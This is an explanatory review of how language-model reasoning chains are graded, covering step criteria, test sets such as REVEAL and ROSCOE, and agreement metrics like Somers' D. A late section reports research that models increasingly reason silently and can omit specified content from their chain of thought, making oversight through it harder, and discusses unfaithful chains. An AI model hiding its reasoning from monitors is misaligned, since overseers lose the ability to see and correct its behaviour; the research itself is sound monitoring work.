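# Grading step-by-step reasoning with language models: Socratic prompts, reasoning graphs and agreement with human judgement

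## Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from all the text before it. When a problem takes several steps, the model usually writes out the steps as well as an answer. These steps form a reasoning chain, also called a reasoning trace, rationale or chain of thought. A grader is any automatic method that scores a reasoning chain or its steps. Many graders are language models themselves, and researchers test graders mostly by comparing their scores with people's scores for the same chains.

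Lee and Hockenmaier's survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) separates the reasoning chain from the answer and from the query, which is the question plus any documents supplied with it. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an early set of automatic scores for reasoning, counts the answer as the last step of the chain, so a wrong answer is also a fault in the reasoning. The boundaries between steps are also a convention. Many graders split the text at line breaks or at the ends of sentences, so the same argument can come out as three steps or six.

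### The water problem

He, Zhang and Roth (2023), in *SOCREVAL*, a study of how to prompt a language model to grade reasoning, print a short chain with one slip in it. The problem comes from GSM8K, a collection of school-level arithmetic word problems. Two girls each get 1/6 of 24 litres of water, and then a boy gets 6 litres. How much is left? The model's solution has three steps:

1. Each girl got 1/6 × 24 = 4 litres.
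2. The girls' 4 litres and the boy's 6 litres make 4 + 6 = 10 litres.
3. That leaves 24 − 10 = 14 litres.

The correct answer is 10. Step 1 is right, but step 2 counts only one girl's share, 4 litres, instead of both girls' shares. The girls took 8 litres between them, so 14 litres went out and 10 remained. Step 3 subtracts correctly but uses a wrong total.

A program that compares the model's 14 with a stored answer of 10 will mark this solution wrong without anyone reading the steps. But if the model had stopped after step 2 and answered 10, the same program would have given it full marks, even though the reasoning omitted one girl's water and the answer was the amount handed out instead of the amount left.

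### Right answers from bad reasoning

Real models often reach answers without deriving them. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition and research-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, looking for cases where the model had searched, guessed or recalled its way to the answer. These shortcuts made up 8.2% of correct answers from Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, the lowest share, and 44.1% of those from GPT-4.1, the highest. GPT-4.1 is an older model included as a weak point of comparison. Among all solutions, right or wrong, shortcuts made up 2.2% on textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

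These figures come from a grader made up of several language models that vote. On solutions that PhD-level experts had labelled, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. At those error rates, false alarms outnumber misses when fewer than about 30% of solutions contain a shortcut, so the lower figures could be too high or too low. Ren and colleagues' conclusion that the true rates must be higher than the reported ones therefore follows only where shortcuts are common.

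It is also somewhat unclear what Ren and colleagues are counting. In one case, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a shortcut because the model skipped the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But it is hard to call the reasoning unsound, because a whole number has only one prime factorisation and the check is therefore conclusive. They acknowledge that every step of a shortcut solution can be correct, in which case a grader that looks for wrong steps will find none.

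Other studies count faults in the chain. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), between 50% and 69% of the correct answers from three small open models came with flawed reasoning, and on GSM8K alone the range was 44% to 63%. "Flawed" means a score below 0.8 on the paper's own scale, so a different cut-off would change these figures. In *GRACE* (2026), a test set with a label for every step, some chains had at least one step that departed from the supplied text or did not follow from it, and 49.5% of those chains still reached the correct answer. Sometimes the model had added a remembered fact that happened to be true. Sometimes it had made a mistake and corrected it later, which is a much milder fault because the finished argument may still support the answer.

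An experiment in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) suggests that a model can be right despite a gap in its argument because it can sometimes produce the answer without working through the steps. The researchers had models give only a final answer and kept several of the most probable candidates. The correct answer was among them in a fair number of cases, especially on problems where the written reasoning had jumped to the right result without support. A narrow range of possible answers makes lucky guesses easier, but the researchers also suspect that models had memorised many of the answers during training.

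### What the grades are for

One use of grading the reasoning is in evaluating models. On a benchmark meant to measure reasoning, correct answers reached without it inflate scores and can change which model ranks first. In Ren and colleagues' results, GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the problems correctly and Kimi-K3 46.9%. When only correct answers reached without a shortcut count, Kimi-K3 leads by 41.7% to 38.0%.

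Grades also help to choose among several attempts at the same problem. In "best-of-N" selection, a model writes N solutions, a grader scores them, and the system returns the best one. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tests how much grading errors hurt this method. The researchers drew 32 answers to each GSM8K problem from a small language model and had an automatic checker pick one. With a perfect checker, 77% of the picks were correct. That fell to 53% when the researchers flipped 10% of the checker's verdicts at random, to 29% with 30% flipped, and to 21% with half flipped, which is no better than picking at random. A checker that looked only at the format of the response also scored 21%. Most of the sampled answers were wrong, so even a low error rate put many wrong answers among the approved ones. None of these checkers judged the reasoning, so the exact numbers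 do not apply to graders that do, but the same problem arises for any grader that has to find a few good solutions among many bad ones.

The third use is training, where a grader's mistakes can do lasting harm because the model learns from them. Developers commonly reward a model for correct final answers, but a mathematical proof has no final number to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a language model to grade proofs and used its score as the reward for a model that writes them. The grader gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with small errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The difficulty in the water problem also arises in training the grader. If it is rewarded for matching experts' scores, it can give a bad proof the right low score while inventing the faults. The researchers added another model to check whether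 the faults are really there.

Lee and Hockenmaier add a fourth use, guiding a search with step scores. The system extends promising partial solutions and drops the others, so it has to grade steps before the chain is finished.

### Kinds of grader

A reference-based grader compares the chain with a solution written by a person, while a reference-free grader works without one. For the water problem, the reference might be 2 × 4 = 8, then 8 + 6 = 14, then 24 − 14 = 10. A reference-based grader would find that the chain has a total of 10 where the reference has 14. A reference-free grader would have to infer from the question's wording alone that there are two shares of 4 litres to count.

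He and colleagues give two reasons for doing without references. References take work to write, and a problem may have more than one good solution. For example, someone could reason that the girls took a third of the water, which leaves 16 litres, and that the boy's 6 brings this down to 10. Every step is right, but none of the intermediate amounts appears in the reference above. Without a reference, though, the grader must be able to follow the problem unaided, which is demanding on hard problems.

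Holistic grading assesses the whole chain at once and returns one grade. Stepwise grading judges each step in order, or stops at the first bad one. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes a prompt of each type. One instructs the grading model to check every claim from the beginning and report the first error. The other tells the model to act as a coordinator at a mathematics olympiad who gives full marks only to a complete proof without gaps. A holistic grader would give the water chain one low mark. A stepwise grader would pass step 1 and fail step 2. If it continued, it would need a rule for step 3, which is correct in itself but relies on a wrong total. Some methods handle this with a reasoning graph, which maps the dependencies between steps.

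A prompted grader is a general language model that is given grading instructions in plain words, with no extra training for the task. With the simplest prompt in He and colleagues' study, the grader gives an overall score from 1 (incomprehensible and wrong) to 5 (clear and correct), so the water chain would get a single number. A process reward model is trained on many labelled examples to give each step of a chain a numerical score. It would return three numbers for the water chain, ideally a high one for step 1 and a low one for step 2. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with the older outcome reward model, which scores only the final answer. The training labels can come from people, automatic procedures or both.

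These distinctions are independent of one another. A prompted grader can be holistic or stepwise and can work with or without a reference. Stepwise graders may also apply different standards. They may check whether a step is true to the question, follows logically, has all its prerequisites in place or helps to reach the answer, and a step can meet some of these standards but fail others.

### Explanation before or after the answer

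The water chain gives its explanation before its answer, while other chains give the answer first. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, call these formats Explain-then-Predict and Predict-then-Explain. Both are still in use. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), for example, has one prompt in each format.

Golovneva and colleagues give an example in which the language model GPT-3 stated its answer before its reasoning. The question was whether Shelley, who is from Virginia and is visiting the city with the famous market where they throw the fish, is likely to be near the Pacific this weekend. She probably is, because the market is in Seattle. GPT-3 answered "No" and then gave four sentences of support, including that such a market could be anywhere in the world.

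A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the answer cannot have shaped it. Ye and Durrett make this point for models that always take the most probable next piece of text. They also tested InstructGPT, a language model of the time, on simple questions about short invented passages. When the explanation came after the answer, it supported the answer in 95% of cases but agreed with the passage in only 52%. When the explanation came first, it supported the answer in 65% of cases and agreed with the passage in 73%. A grader that gives credit whenever the explanation fits the answer would therefore have overrated the answer-first explanations.

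Putting the explanation first does not guarantee that the model used it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested a small model after training that rewarded only correct answers. They cut its reasoning chains off at successive points and forced it to answer at once. On 18 of 40 tasks, this made almost no difference to the probability of the final answer. A grader cannot tell from reading a chain whether it is faithful, that is, whether it reflects how the model reached its answer, so a high grade shows only that the written argument holds up.

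The formats also matter for comparing graders, because the usual test sets mix them. He and colleagues use four sets of chains with human grades, all from Golovneva and colleagues. They class GSM8K as explain-first and the other three as answer-first: e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?), DROP (questions about a passage, often with counting or sums) and Cosmos QA (common-sense questions about everyday stories). In these three, the model is given a proposed answer as a claim and has to write whether the passage supports it. One DROP item pairs a report of an American football game with the claim that Chaz Schilens scored the first touchdown. In the examples that He and colleagues print, the "Yes" or "No" comes at the end, so "answer-first" refers to the position of the claim, not the verdict. On GSM8K a grader has to follow a calculation to its result, while on the other sets it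 mostly judges a sentence or two of justification. A grader that does the first well may not do the second well, and an average over all four sets hides the difference.

Anyone choosing a grader needs to know which graders agree with people, how closely, and on what kind of reasoning. The published figures do not show this directly, because they measure different things. Some are rank correlations such as Somers' D, which compares a grader's ordering of reasoning chains with the human ordering, and others measure how often a grader finds the first wrong step. The studies also used different chains and gave their human graders different instructions.

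## What counts as a good reasoning step

Lee and Hockenmaier group the standards researchers apply to reasoning steps into four criteria: groundedness, validity, coherence and utility. A step can fail several at once.

A step is grounded if it agrees with the query. If the query includes a document that gives New York as the birthplace of the drummer Buddy Rich, a step that places his birth in Chicago is ungrounded. A step that silently corrected an error in the document would also be ungrounded, because groundedness measures agreement with the query rather than factual accuracy.

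Validity concerns the inference. Researchers who work on factual and common-sense questions usually call a step valid if the earlier steps entail it, meaning that it must be true if they are. Some require only that the step not contradict the earlier ones. Researchers in mathematics usually mean that the step is correct, for example that a sum is right. Requiring only non-contradiction is by far the weakest test. In the water problem, "the boy was thirsty" would pass it even though nothing in the problem supports that claim.

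A step is coherent if the chain has already stated everything the step relies on. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of "Next, we add 42 to 16", which is incoherent in a chain that never explained where 42 came from. Researchers can produce incoherent chains by shuffling the steps of a good one. How much a writer may leave unsaid is a matter of judgement, though. Two research teams labelled the same collection of science explanations, and only one counted "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step.

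A step has utility if it helps reach the correct answer. In the Game of 24, a player must make 24 from four numbers. Given 4, 5, 6 and 7, one solution is 5 + 7 = 12, then 12 − 6 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24. A player who starts with 4 + 5 = 9 has added correctly but can no longer win, because no combination of 9, 6 and 7 makes 24.

Researchers measure a step's utility in two ways, which can disagree. The first is progress, meaning whether the step belongs to a correct solution. The second is the probability that a model continuing from that step will get the right answer, which researchers can estimate without human labels by letting the model finish several times. Suppose the water chain included "Each girl got less than the boy" after step 1. The remark is true but makes no progress. It could still score high on the second measure, because the model is about as likely to finish correctly as it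 was before.

### Steps that meet one criterion and fail another

Lee and Hockenmaier use the false step "Albert Einstein died in 1965" to distinguish groundedness from validity. If the query gives the year as 1955, the step is ungrounded. If earlier steps state that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the step is invalid, because those steps imply that he died in 1955.

An inference can also be valid when its facts are wrong. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chain that puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million and that of California at 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The Texas figure is wrong, but the conclusion follows from the two figures. If the chain had given both populations correctly and still chosen Texas, its conclusion would have been invalid.

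Real mistakes are often harder to classify. Step 2 of the water chain adds 4 and 6, omitting one girl's share. One annotator could call it ungrounded because the question mentions two girls. Another could call it invalid because "each girl got 4 litres" does not imply that the girls got 4 litres between them. Both would be right, which is a problem for any test that scores graders by type of error.

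A reasoning step can be valid but incoherent if the chain skips a step before it. Suppose a model writes "Each girl got 4 litres" and then "That leaves 24 − 14 = 10 litres". Lee and Hockenmaier would call the second step valid because a reader can work out the 14 from the question. The step is still incoherent because the chain never stated the 14. Many researchers treat coherence as a part of validity, and a grader built on that view could fail an expert's solution for faulty logic when its only problem is that it is terse.

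A chain can also reach the right answer through an invalid step. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, imagine a question about the profit on an item bought for $40 and sold for $55. The chain miscalculates 55 − 40 as 10, adds an unexplained "$5 adjustment" and gives the correct answer, $15. They also describe the opposite case, in which a model reasons correctly throughout but copies down the wrong answer.

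Solutions to hard problems often reach correct answers through invalid steps. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a result from ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. Among solutions with correct answers to olympiad-level Omni-MATH problems, as many as 51.8% contained an invalid step. This rate measures something different from Ren and colleagues' shortcut rates, because a shortcut solution may have no wrong step.

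### Older names for the same faults

Before the survey, Golovneva and colleagues read reasoning chains from GPT-3 and other models, then listed nine types of error for ROSCOE. These types only roughly match the four criteria.

| ROSCOE error type | What it covers | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Faulty or odd wording | None |
| Factuality | A detail that differs from the question, such as the wrong person catching the fish | Groundedness |
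| Hallucination | Irrelevant or wrong information from outside the question, such as 2 ounces of meat in two vegetarian meals | Groundedness, sometimes utility |
| Redundancy | Information that the answer does not need, even if true | Utility |
| Repetition | An earlier step in other words | Utility |
| Missing step | A gap that keeps the chain from the correct answer | Coherence in some cases |
| Coherency | Steps that contradict each other or do not form a connected account | Validity, partly coherence |
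| Commonsense | Ignorance of a general fact, such as "all ducks are birds" | No clear match |
| Arithmetic | A wrong calculation | Validity |

"Coherency" is the most misleading name here, because two steps that contradict each other have a validity problem in the survey's terms. "Missing step" does not fit the survey's criteria neatly either. One of Golovneva and colleagues' problems asks how many pairs of legs there are on a farm with 10 two-legged and 15 four-legged animals. The animals have 80 legs, or 40 pairs. A chain that stopped at 80 would lack the last step, but every step it contained could be grounded, valid and coherent. The four criteria apply to steps the model wrote, so a stepwise grader must also check that the chain has answered the question.

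General knowledge, such as the fact that ducks are birds, is also hard to classify. It is usually not in the query, so groundedness in the strict sense does not cover it. If a chain relies on such a fact without stating it, the fault might be one of coherence. If the chain gets the fact wrong, an annotator might call it a validity error or add a category for world knowledge.

Other common terms vary even more in meaning. "Factuality" often means agreement with reliable sources, which excludes errors such as miscopying a number from the question, but ROSCOE's "factuality" error type covers exactly those mistakes. "Hallucination" can mean any text that is nonsensical or departs from the source, which covers failures of groundedness, validity and coherence, but some researchers use it only for failures of groundedness. "Informativeness" is close to utility. An informative step adds something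 new that helps reach the answer, so repetition and irrelevance both count against it.

"Faithfulness" has two meanings. Many researchers call a step faithful if it is consistent with the query and the previous steps, and ROSCOE's "faithfulness" scores measure how closely the steps match the source text. Others use the word for whether the steps reflect how the model actually reached its answer. Faithfulness scores from two papers may therefore not be comparable.

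### How annotators labelled REVEAL

Jacovi and colleagues built a test set called REVEAL, in which people judged facts and inferences separately. Its main part has 1,002 reasoning chains with 3,360 steps in total, written by three language models in answer to 704 questions. The questions come from four collections: yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, yes-or-no questions on sport, questions that combine two facts, and questions that call for rough estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week.

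Annotators first marked whether each step was relevant to the question. They then marked whether it introduced a fact that needed an outside source, drew an inference from earlier steps, or did both. To judge the groundedness of facts, they read up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and decided whether these fully supported the step, partly supported it, contradicted it or did neither. For inferences, they assumed that every stated fact was true and judged only whether the step followed. Jacovi and colleagues split the work this way because checking a sentence against a paragraph and thinking through an argument interfere with each other.

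In 77.3% of the chains, at least one step lacked full support from the evidence, but only 18.5% had an invalid inference. However, of the 40 unsupported steps the researchers examined, 21 were true. In most of these, the retrieved paragraph was relevant but the reader needed further knowledge to connect it to the step. In others, the search had found the wrong paragraph, so a low groundedness score may partly result from search errors.

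Five annotators judged each item, and they often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for inferences. In 18% of the chains, fewer than three annotators agreed on a label for at least one step. The researchers moved these chains to a separate set and tested graders only on the rest. REVEAL scores therefore measure performance on the clearer cases, and graders would probably do worse on the full range.

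The disputed inferences show cases that the definition of validity does not settle. Of 52 such steps, 42% involved a calculation or a unit of measurement, and 29% came after an invalid inference in an earlier step. Jacovi and colleagues leave undefined whether a step that follows correctly from a false conclusion is correct. Graders that use a reasoning graph need a rule for such steps, and some label the inherited fault separately as an accumulation error.

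### Whether skill at one criterion carries over

Lee and Hockenmaier used published scores from three benchmarks to test whether the criteria are distinct, by checking whether a grader that was good at one was good at all of them. For groundedness and validity, they used REVEAL, where the researchers had tried five graders on both tasks. Four were prompted with eight worked examples. The fifth was a T5 classifier, a smaller model that other researchers had trained to decide whether one text supports another.

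| Grader | Groundedness (macro-F1) | Validity (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| T5 classifier | 88.4 | 47.3 |
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2-20B | 65.2 | 59.4 |

Macro-F1 averages a grader's accuracy on good steps and on bad ones, so a grader cannot score well by approving everything. A grader that approved every inference in REVEAL would get about 45. The T5 classifier, the best of the five at groundedness, did hardly better than that on validity. It tended to reject inferences, while the prompted graders tended to accept them. It led on groundedness only when graders had to decide whether a paragraph supported a step. When they also had to tell a contradicted step from an unsupported one, the classifier fell to 55.0 and PaLM-2-L led with 70.7.

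Lee and Hockenmaier conclude that skill does not transfer between judging groundedness and judging validity, but the evidence for this is thin. Without the T5 classifier, the four prompted graders rank in the same order on both criteria, apart from a tie between GPT-3 and Flan-UL2. The scores do show that a model trained to match claims with evidence may be nearly useless for judging inferences. This matters because several early graders, including part of ROSCOE, used such models to judge logic. REVEAL also suggests that validity is harder for prompted graders to judge than groundedness, at least for the models tested, which are all now several generations old.

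The same study offers some support for judging the criteria separately. Jacovi and colleagues asked each prompted grader for a single verdict on the whole chain, then derived a second verdict from its separate judgements of each step's relevance, type, groundedness and validity. The second method scored higher for all four models, with PaLM-2-L rising from 61.9 to 76.4 and GPT-3 from 35.6 to 71.9. It is unclear how much of the gain came from separating the criteria, since the method also divided the chain into steps. In addition, about 80% of the chains were faulty, which favours any procedure that rejects a chain as soon as one check fails.

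Validity and coherence are much more closely correlated. PRMBench, a test set that sorts faulty mathematical solutions by type of error, has one category for steps that contradict each other and another for missing premises. Graders that did well on the first generally did well on the second. This does not prove that the two tasks require the same skill, since better models tend to be better at most things, and Lee and Hockenmaier warn against treating the criteria as duplicates. Still, a grader chosen for how well it judges validity will probably also be decent at detecting gaps.

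The link between validity and utility is weaker. The survey compared each grader's score on ProcessBench, which measures validity, with how often it picked a solution with the correct answer in best-of-N selection. Process reward models trained on utility labels were clearly worse at finding invalid steps than those trained on validity labels, even when both started from the same language model.

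This is partly because of how researchers make utility labels. For Math-Shepherd, a widely used training set, they had a model continue from each step eight times and labelled the step good if any attempt reached the right answer. A wrong step passes this test if the model later recovers from it or guesses the answer in one of the eight attempts. Other researchers trained a strong process reward model by keeping only the examples in which the utility and correctness labels agreed. So utility labels are useful, but a grader trained only on them may be predicting whether the solution will reach the right answer when its user wants to know whether the step is correct.

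### Mistakes that a model takes back

Newer reasoning models write long chains in which they try an approach, flag a problem and start again. For the water problem, such a model might write that 4 + 6 = 10, then "Wait, there are two girls, so the total is 8 + 6 = 14", and finally that 24 − 14 = 10. The final argument and answer are correct, but a grader still has to decide whether the abandoned sum counts as an error.

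Under the usual definitions, a mistaken step counts as bad even if the model later corrects it. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that such a step will get low marks for validity and utility, and they consider existing methods unsuited to chains that contain one. The correction may also score badly. If validity means not contradicting earlier steps, "the total is 14" is invalid when it corrects "the total is 10", although it is the better step. REVEAL's rule does not help, because it leaves inferences after an invalid one undefined, and that includes the correction. This hardly mattered for REVEAL, whose chains averaged 3.4 steps, but it matters a great deal for a chain of several hundred.

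A single abandoned mistake can also pull down the grade for a whole chain. The score that Shukla and colleagues propose includes a measure of step validity that combines the geometric mean of the step scores with the lowest step score. Suppose nine steps in a ten-step chain score 0.95 and one, a mistake that the model later corrects, scores 0.05. The geometric mean is about 0.71 and the lowest score is 0.05, so with equal weights the chain gets 0.38. If all ten steps had scored 0.95, it would have got 0.95. The formula is meant to prevent many good steps from masking one fatal error, but it doesn't distinguish a fatal error from one that the model has already corrected.

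Human annotators can make this distinction if asked. Shukla and colleagues plan to have two annotators mark the earliest invalid step in each chain and, separately, whether there was a "legitimate recovery". This seems the right approach, because someone studying where models go wrong needs the invalid step marked even if the model later abandoned it, while someone deciding whether to trust the solution needs to know only whether the final argument still depends on that step. A model can write "wait" and state a correction but then keep using the old total, so a grader has to trace which numbers the later steps use.

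Utility labels based on the chance of success have the opposite problem. A model that is better at catching its own mistakes will more often reach the right answer after making one, so more of its wrong steps will get a good label.

### Sound reasoning and faithful reasoning

All four criteria apply to the text of the chain, so a chain can meet every one of them and still be unfaithful. Lee and Hockenmaier include one kind of unfaithfulness under coherence, a final answer that the previous steps do not support. This covers only cases that are visible in the text. Yu and colleagues found that cutting the reasoning short often left the answer almost unchanged, which a reader could not have seen from the chain itself.

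Recent models give more reason to keep the two apart, because they can do more without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before their release, measured this with mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when the researchers told them to.

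AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents these results as part of a wider decline in the properties that let an overseer catch a model's bad behaviour. The abstract of the underlying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

A written chain of reasoning is not false just because the model could have solved the problem without it. A person who can do a sum in their head may still write out the working honestly. But if a model could not have solved the problem without writing, the writing must have contributed to the answer, and we can no longer infer this for the growing range of problems that models can solve without writing.

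The cause seems to lie partly in how well models learn to predict text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that silent reasoning improves as a model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, falls. Developers are always trying to lower perplexity. Some changes to network design also improved silent reasoning. Later reinforcement learning, and training on text from other models, could increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring through the chain of thought to get harder as models improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity.

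Some evidence suggests that training can also make chains more useful to a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model for chains that carry information about its own output. The method was tried on three models whose chains had become less useful to a monitor through earlier training, and it improved the chains of all three. The reward does not require labels for which chains are faithful. However, a chain can make the output predictable without describing how the model produced it, so this is progress on monitoring more than a solution to faithfulness.

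Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a reasoning step by changing the step and checking whether the answer changes. The score that Shukla and colleagues propose includes such a test. An editor changes one claim in the chain, and a model that reads the edited chain should change its answer in the direction the researchers predicted. They have not yet run the study, and they claim only that the score evaluates the written text, not the model's internal computation. Their design makes this limit unavoidable because, to keep the test independent, the model that reads the edited chain must come from a different family from the one that wrote it. If the answer changes, the written step matters to the model that read it, but the original model may never have used that step.

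Grading the written argument is enough for many purposes. Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on how the model found it, and a person choosing between two solutions to the water problem needs the one that counts both girls. But it isn't enough when the grade is meant to explain why a model acted as it did or predict what it will do next, because a chain can get full marks for an argument that played no part in the model's decision.

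## Agreement with human raters and the first metrics it was used to test

Agreement with human raters depends on who the raters were, which reasoning chains they saw and what they had to decide. For the early graders, most of these conditions were set by one collection of ratings, which Golovneva and colleagues gathered for ROSCOE. Researchers later used it to test ReCEval (a second set of metrics) and SocREval.

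### How people rated the chains

Golovneva and colleagues first tried anonymous crowd workers, who made too many mistakes even when paid an average of more than $30 an hour. They replaced them with five expert annotators, who needed about two and a half minutes for each chain of a few sentences of school arithmetic.

The experts gave each whole chain two ratings from 1 to 5, one for overall quality (whether the response answered the question "in a well-justified manner") and one for whether the text made sense, even if it missed the point. They then answered yes-or-no questions about ROSCOE's error types, most of them for each step. When they checked a step's arithmetic, they had to ignore mistakes carried over from earlier steps, so the subtraction in step 3 of the water chain would pass. They rated the water chain 2 for overall quality.

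All the chains come from GPT-3 or systems built on it. The GSM8K solutions already existed, and for the other tasks the researchers prompted GPT-3 with a few worked examples. Not all of these examples were sound; one for e-SNLI rejects a claim about tomato sauce on the grounds that "Salsa di pomodoro is made of peppers".

| Task | Rated chains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | Tina buys three 12-packs of soda and six people drink some. How many cans are left? |
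| e-SNLI | 151 | Two women embrace while holding takeaway packages. Are men fighting outside a deli? |
| DROP | 210 | A passage gives the sizes of two armies in 1675. Was the difference 14,000? |
| Cosmos QA | 195 | A man asks whether he needs a legal divorce. Is it because he wants to marry someone else? |
| SemEval | 209 | Someone wraps a tie for Father's Day. Was the present for Christmas? |

SemEval consists of questions about short accounts of everyday activities. Golovneva and colleagues did not get approval to release the SemEval ratings, so later studies use the other four tasks, which have 756 chains in total.

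The overall quality rating covers the answer as well as the argument. When He and colleagues split the GSM8K chains by whether the answer was correct, the correct ones mostly had high human ratings and the others had clearly lower ones. A grader could therefore agree fairly well with the experts on GSM8K just by solving the problem and comparing answers. Of the individual error types, missing steps and incoherence were most closely related to the overall rating.

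A grader's agreement with one expert is hard to interpret without knowing how well a second expert would agree with the first. Golovneva and colleagues don't report agreement among their annotators or say how many of the five rated each chain. On REVEAL, agreement among annotators was only moderate. Suppose a grader's correlation with the ROSCOE ratings is 0.8. If two experts would also correlate at 0.8 with each other, the grader is as good as a second expert, and the remaining disagreement may be a matter of taste. If they would correlate at 0.95, the grader is making mistakes that an expert would not.

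### What Somers' D measures

These studies measure correlation with Somers' D, which compares two orderings pair by pair. A pair of chains is concordant if the human and the grader prefer the same chain, and discordant if they prefer different ones. Somers' D is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the number of pairs the human did not rate as tied.

Suppose a human scores four chains 5, 4, 2 and 2, and a grader scores them 5, 5, 3 and 1. Four chains make six pairs, but the human tied the last two chains, so that pair is excluded. Four of the remaining five pairs are concordant, meaning the grader prefers the same chain as the human. The fifth is neither concordant nor discordant, because the human prefers the first chain to the second but the grader ties them. Somers' D is therefore (4 − 0)/5 = 0.8.

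The two sets of scores match exactly on one of the four chains, so the grader's accuracy is 25%. Its mean absolute error, the average distance between the two scores, is 0.75 points. If it had given 3, 2, 1 and 1 instead, Somers' D would have risen to a perfect 1, but accuracy would have fallen to zero and the mean error would have doubled to 1.5 points. That harsher grader would be ideal for picking the best of several solutions, but useless for a rule that accepts every chain scoring 4 or more, because the rule would reject all four.

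Accuracy can also overstate how well a grader agrees with people. If they give 90 of 100 chains a score of 5, a grader that always returns 5 is 90% accurate, but its Somers' D is 0 because it never ranks one chain above another.

Kendall's tau starts from the same count of concordant and discordant pairs but divides it differently. The simplest version divides by the total number of pairs, which gives 4/6, or 0.67, in the example. A common variant, tau-b, adjusts for ties on both sides and gives 0.8 here. The choice matters more when the human label is only yes or no. Suppose two chains out of ten contain an error, and a grader gives all ten different scores, with those two lowest. No grader could do better, but the human labels distinguish only 16 of the 45 pairs, so the simple tau is 0.36 and tau-b is 0.60, while Somers' D is 1. Golovneva and colleagues chose Somers' D because most of their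 labels are yes-or-no judgements of whether an error is present.

With yes-or-no labels and no ties, a Somers' D of 0.64 means that the grader will score a randomly chosen faulty chain lower than a randomly chosen clean one 82% of the time, and higher 18% of the time. A value of 0.2 means 60% and 40%.

When the grader gives two items the same score, the pair stays in the denominator but adds nothing to the numerator. Breaking the tie at random would also add nothing on average. A language model that can only answer with a whole number from 1 to 5 therefore loses credit, compared with metrics that return many decimal places, only for distinctions it could have made but didn't.

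Different metrics can give quite different figures for the same grades. He et al. used a simple prompt to ask GPT-4 for an overall quality score. Across the four released tasks, its grades had a Somers' D of 0.40, a Kendall's tau of 0.49, an accuracy of 48% and a mean absolute error of 0.91 points. A reader who saw the 0.40 in one paper and the 0.49 in another could easily conclude that they came from two graders of different quality.

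### How ROSCOE scores a chain

ROSCOE has 18 metrics in four groups, none of which involves prompting a language model to judge the reasoning. The largest group measures how closely the wording and meaning of the reasoning chain match the question and any passage that comes with it.

These metrics rely on an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get lists that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how similar the directions are, from −1 to 1. For each step *h*ᵢ, ROSCOE finds the most similar source sentence *s*ⱼ and rescales the cosine so that it runs from 0 to 1:

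alignment of *h*ᵢ = [1 + maxⱼ cos(*h*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ)] / 2

If the closest source sentence has a cosine of 0.6 with the step, the step scores 0.8. The average over all the steps is the chain's "faithfulness" score. Other metrics in the group use the same comparison in different directions. Informativeness, for example, also compares each source sentence with its closest step, so a chain that ignores part of the question scores lower.

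Similar sentences can state different sums, which is a serious weakness of similarity-based metrics in arithmetic. In one GSM8K problem, Rory orders two subs at $7.50, two bags of chips at $1.50 and two cookies at $1.00, with a 20% delivery fee and a $5 tip. The chain counts only one of each item, the same kind of mistake as counting one girl in the water problem, and arrives at $17 instead of $29. Its faithfulness score was still 0.801, among the highest in the set, because its steps mention all the right things. Over the whole GSM8K set, faithfulness had no relation to this type of error, with a Somers' D of 0.014.

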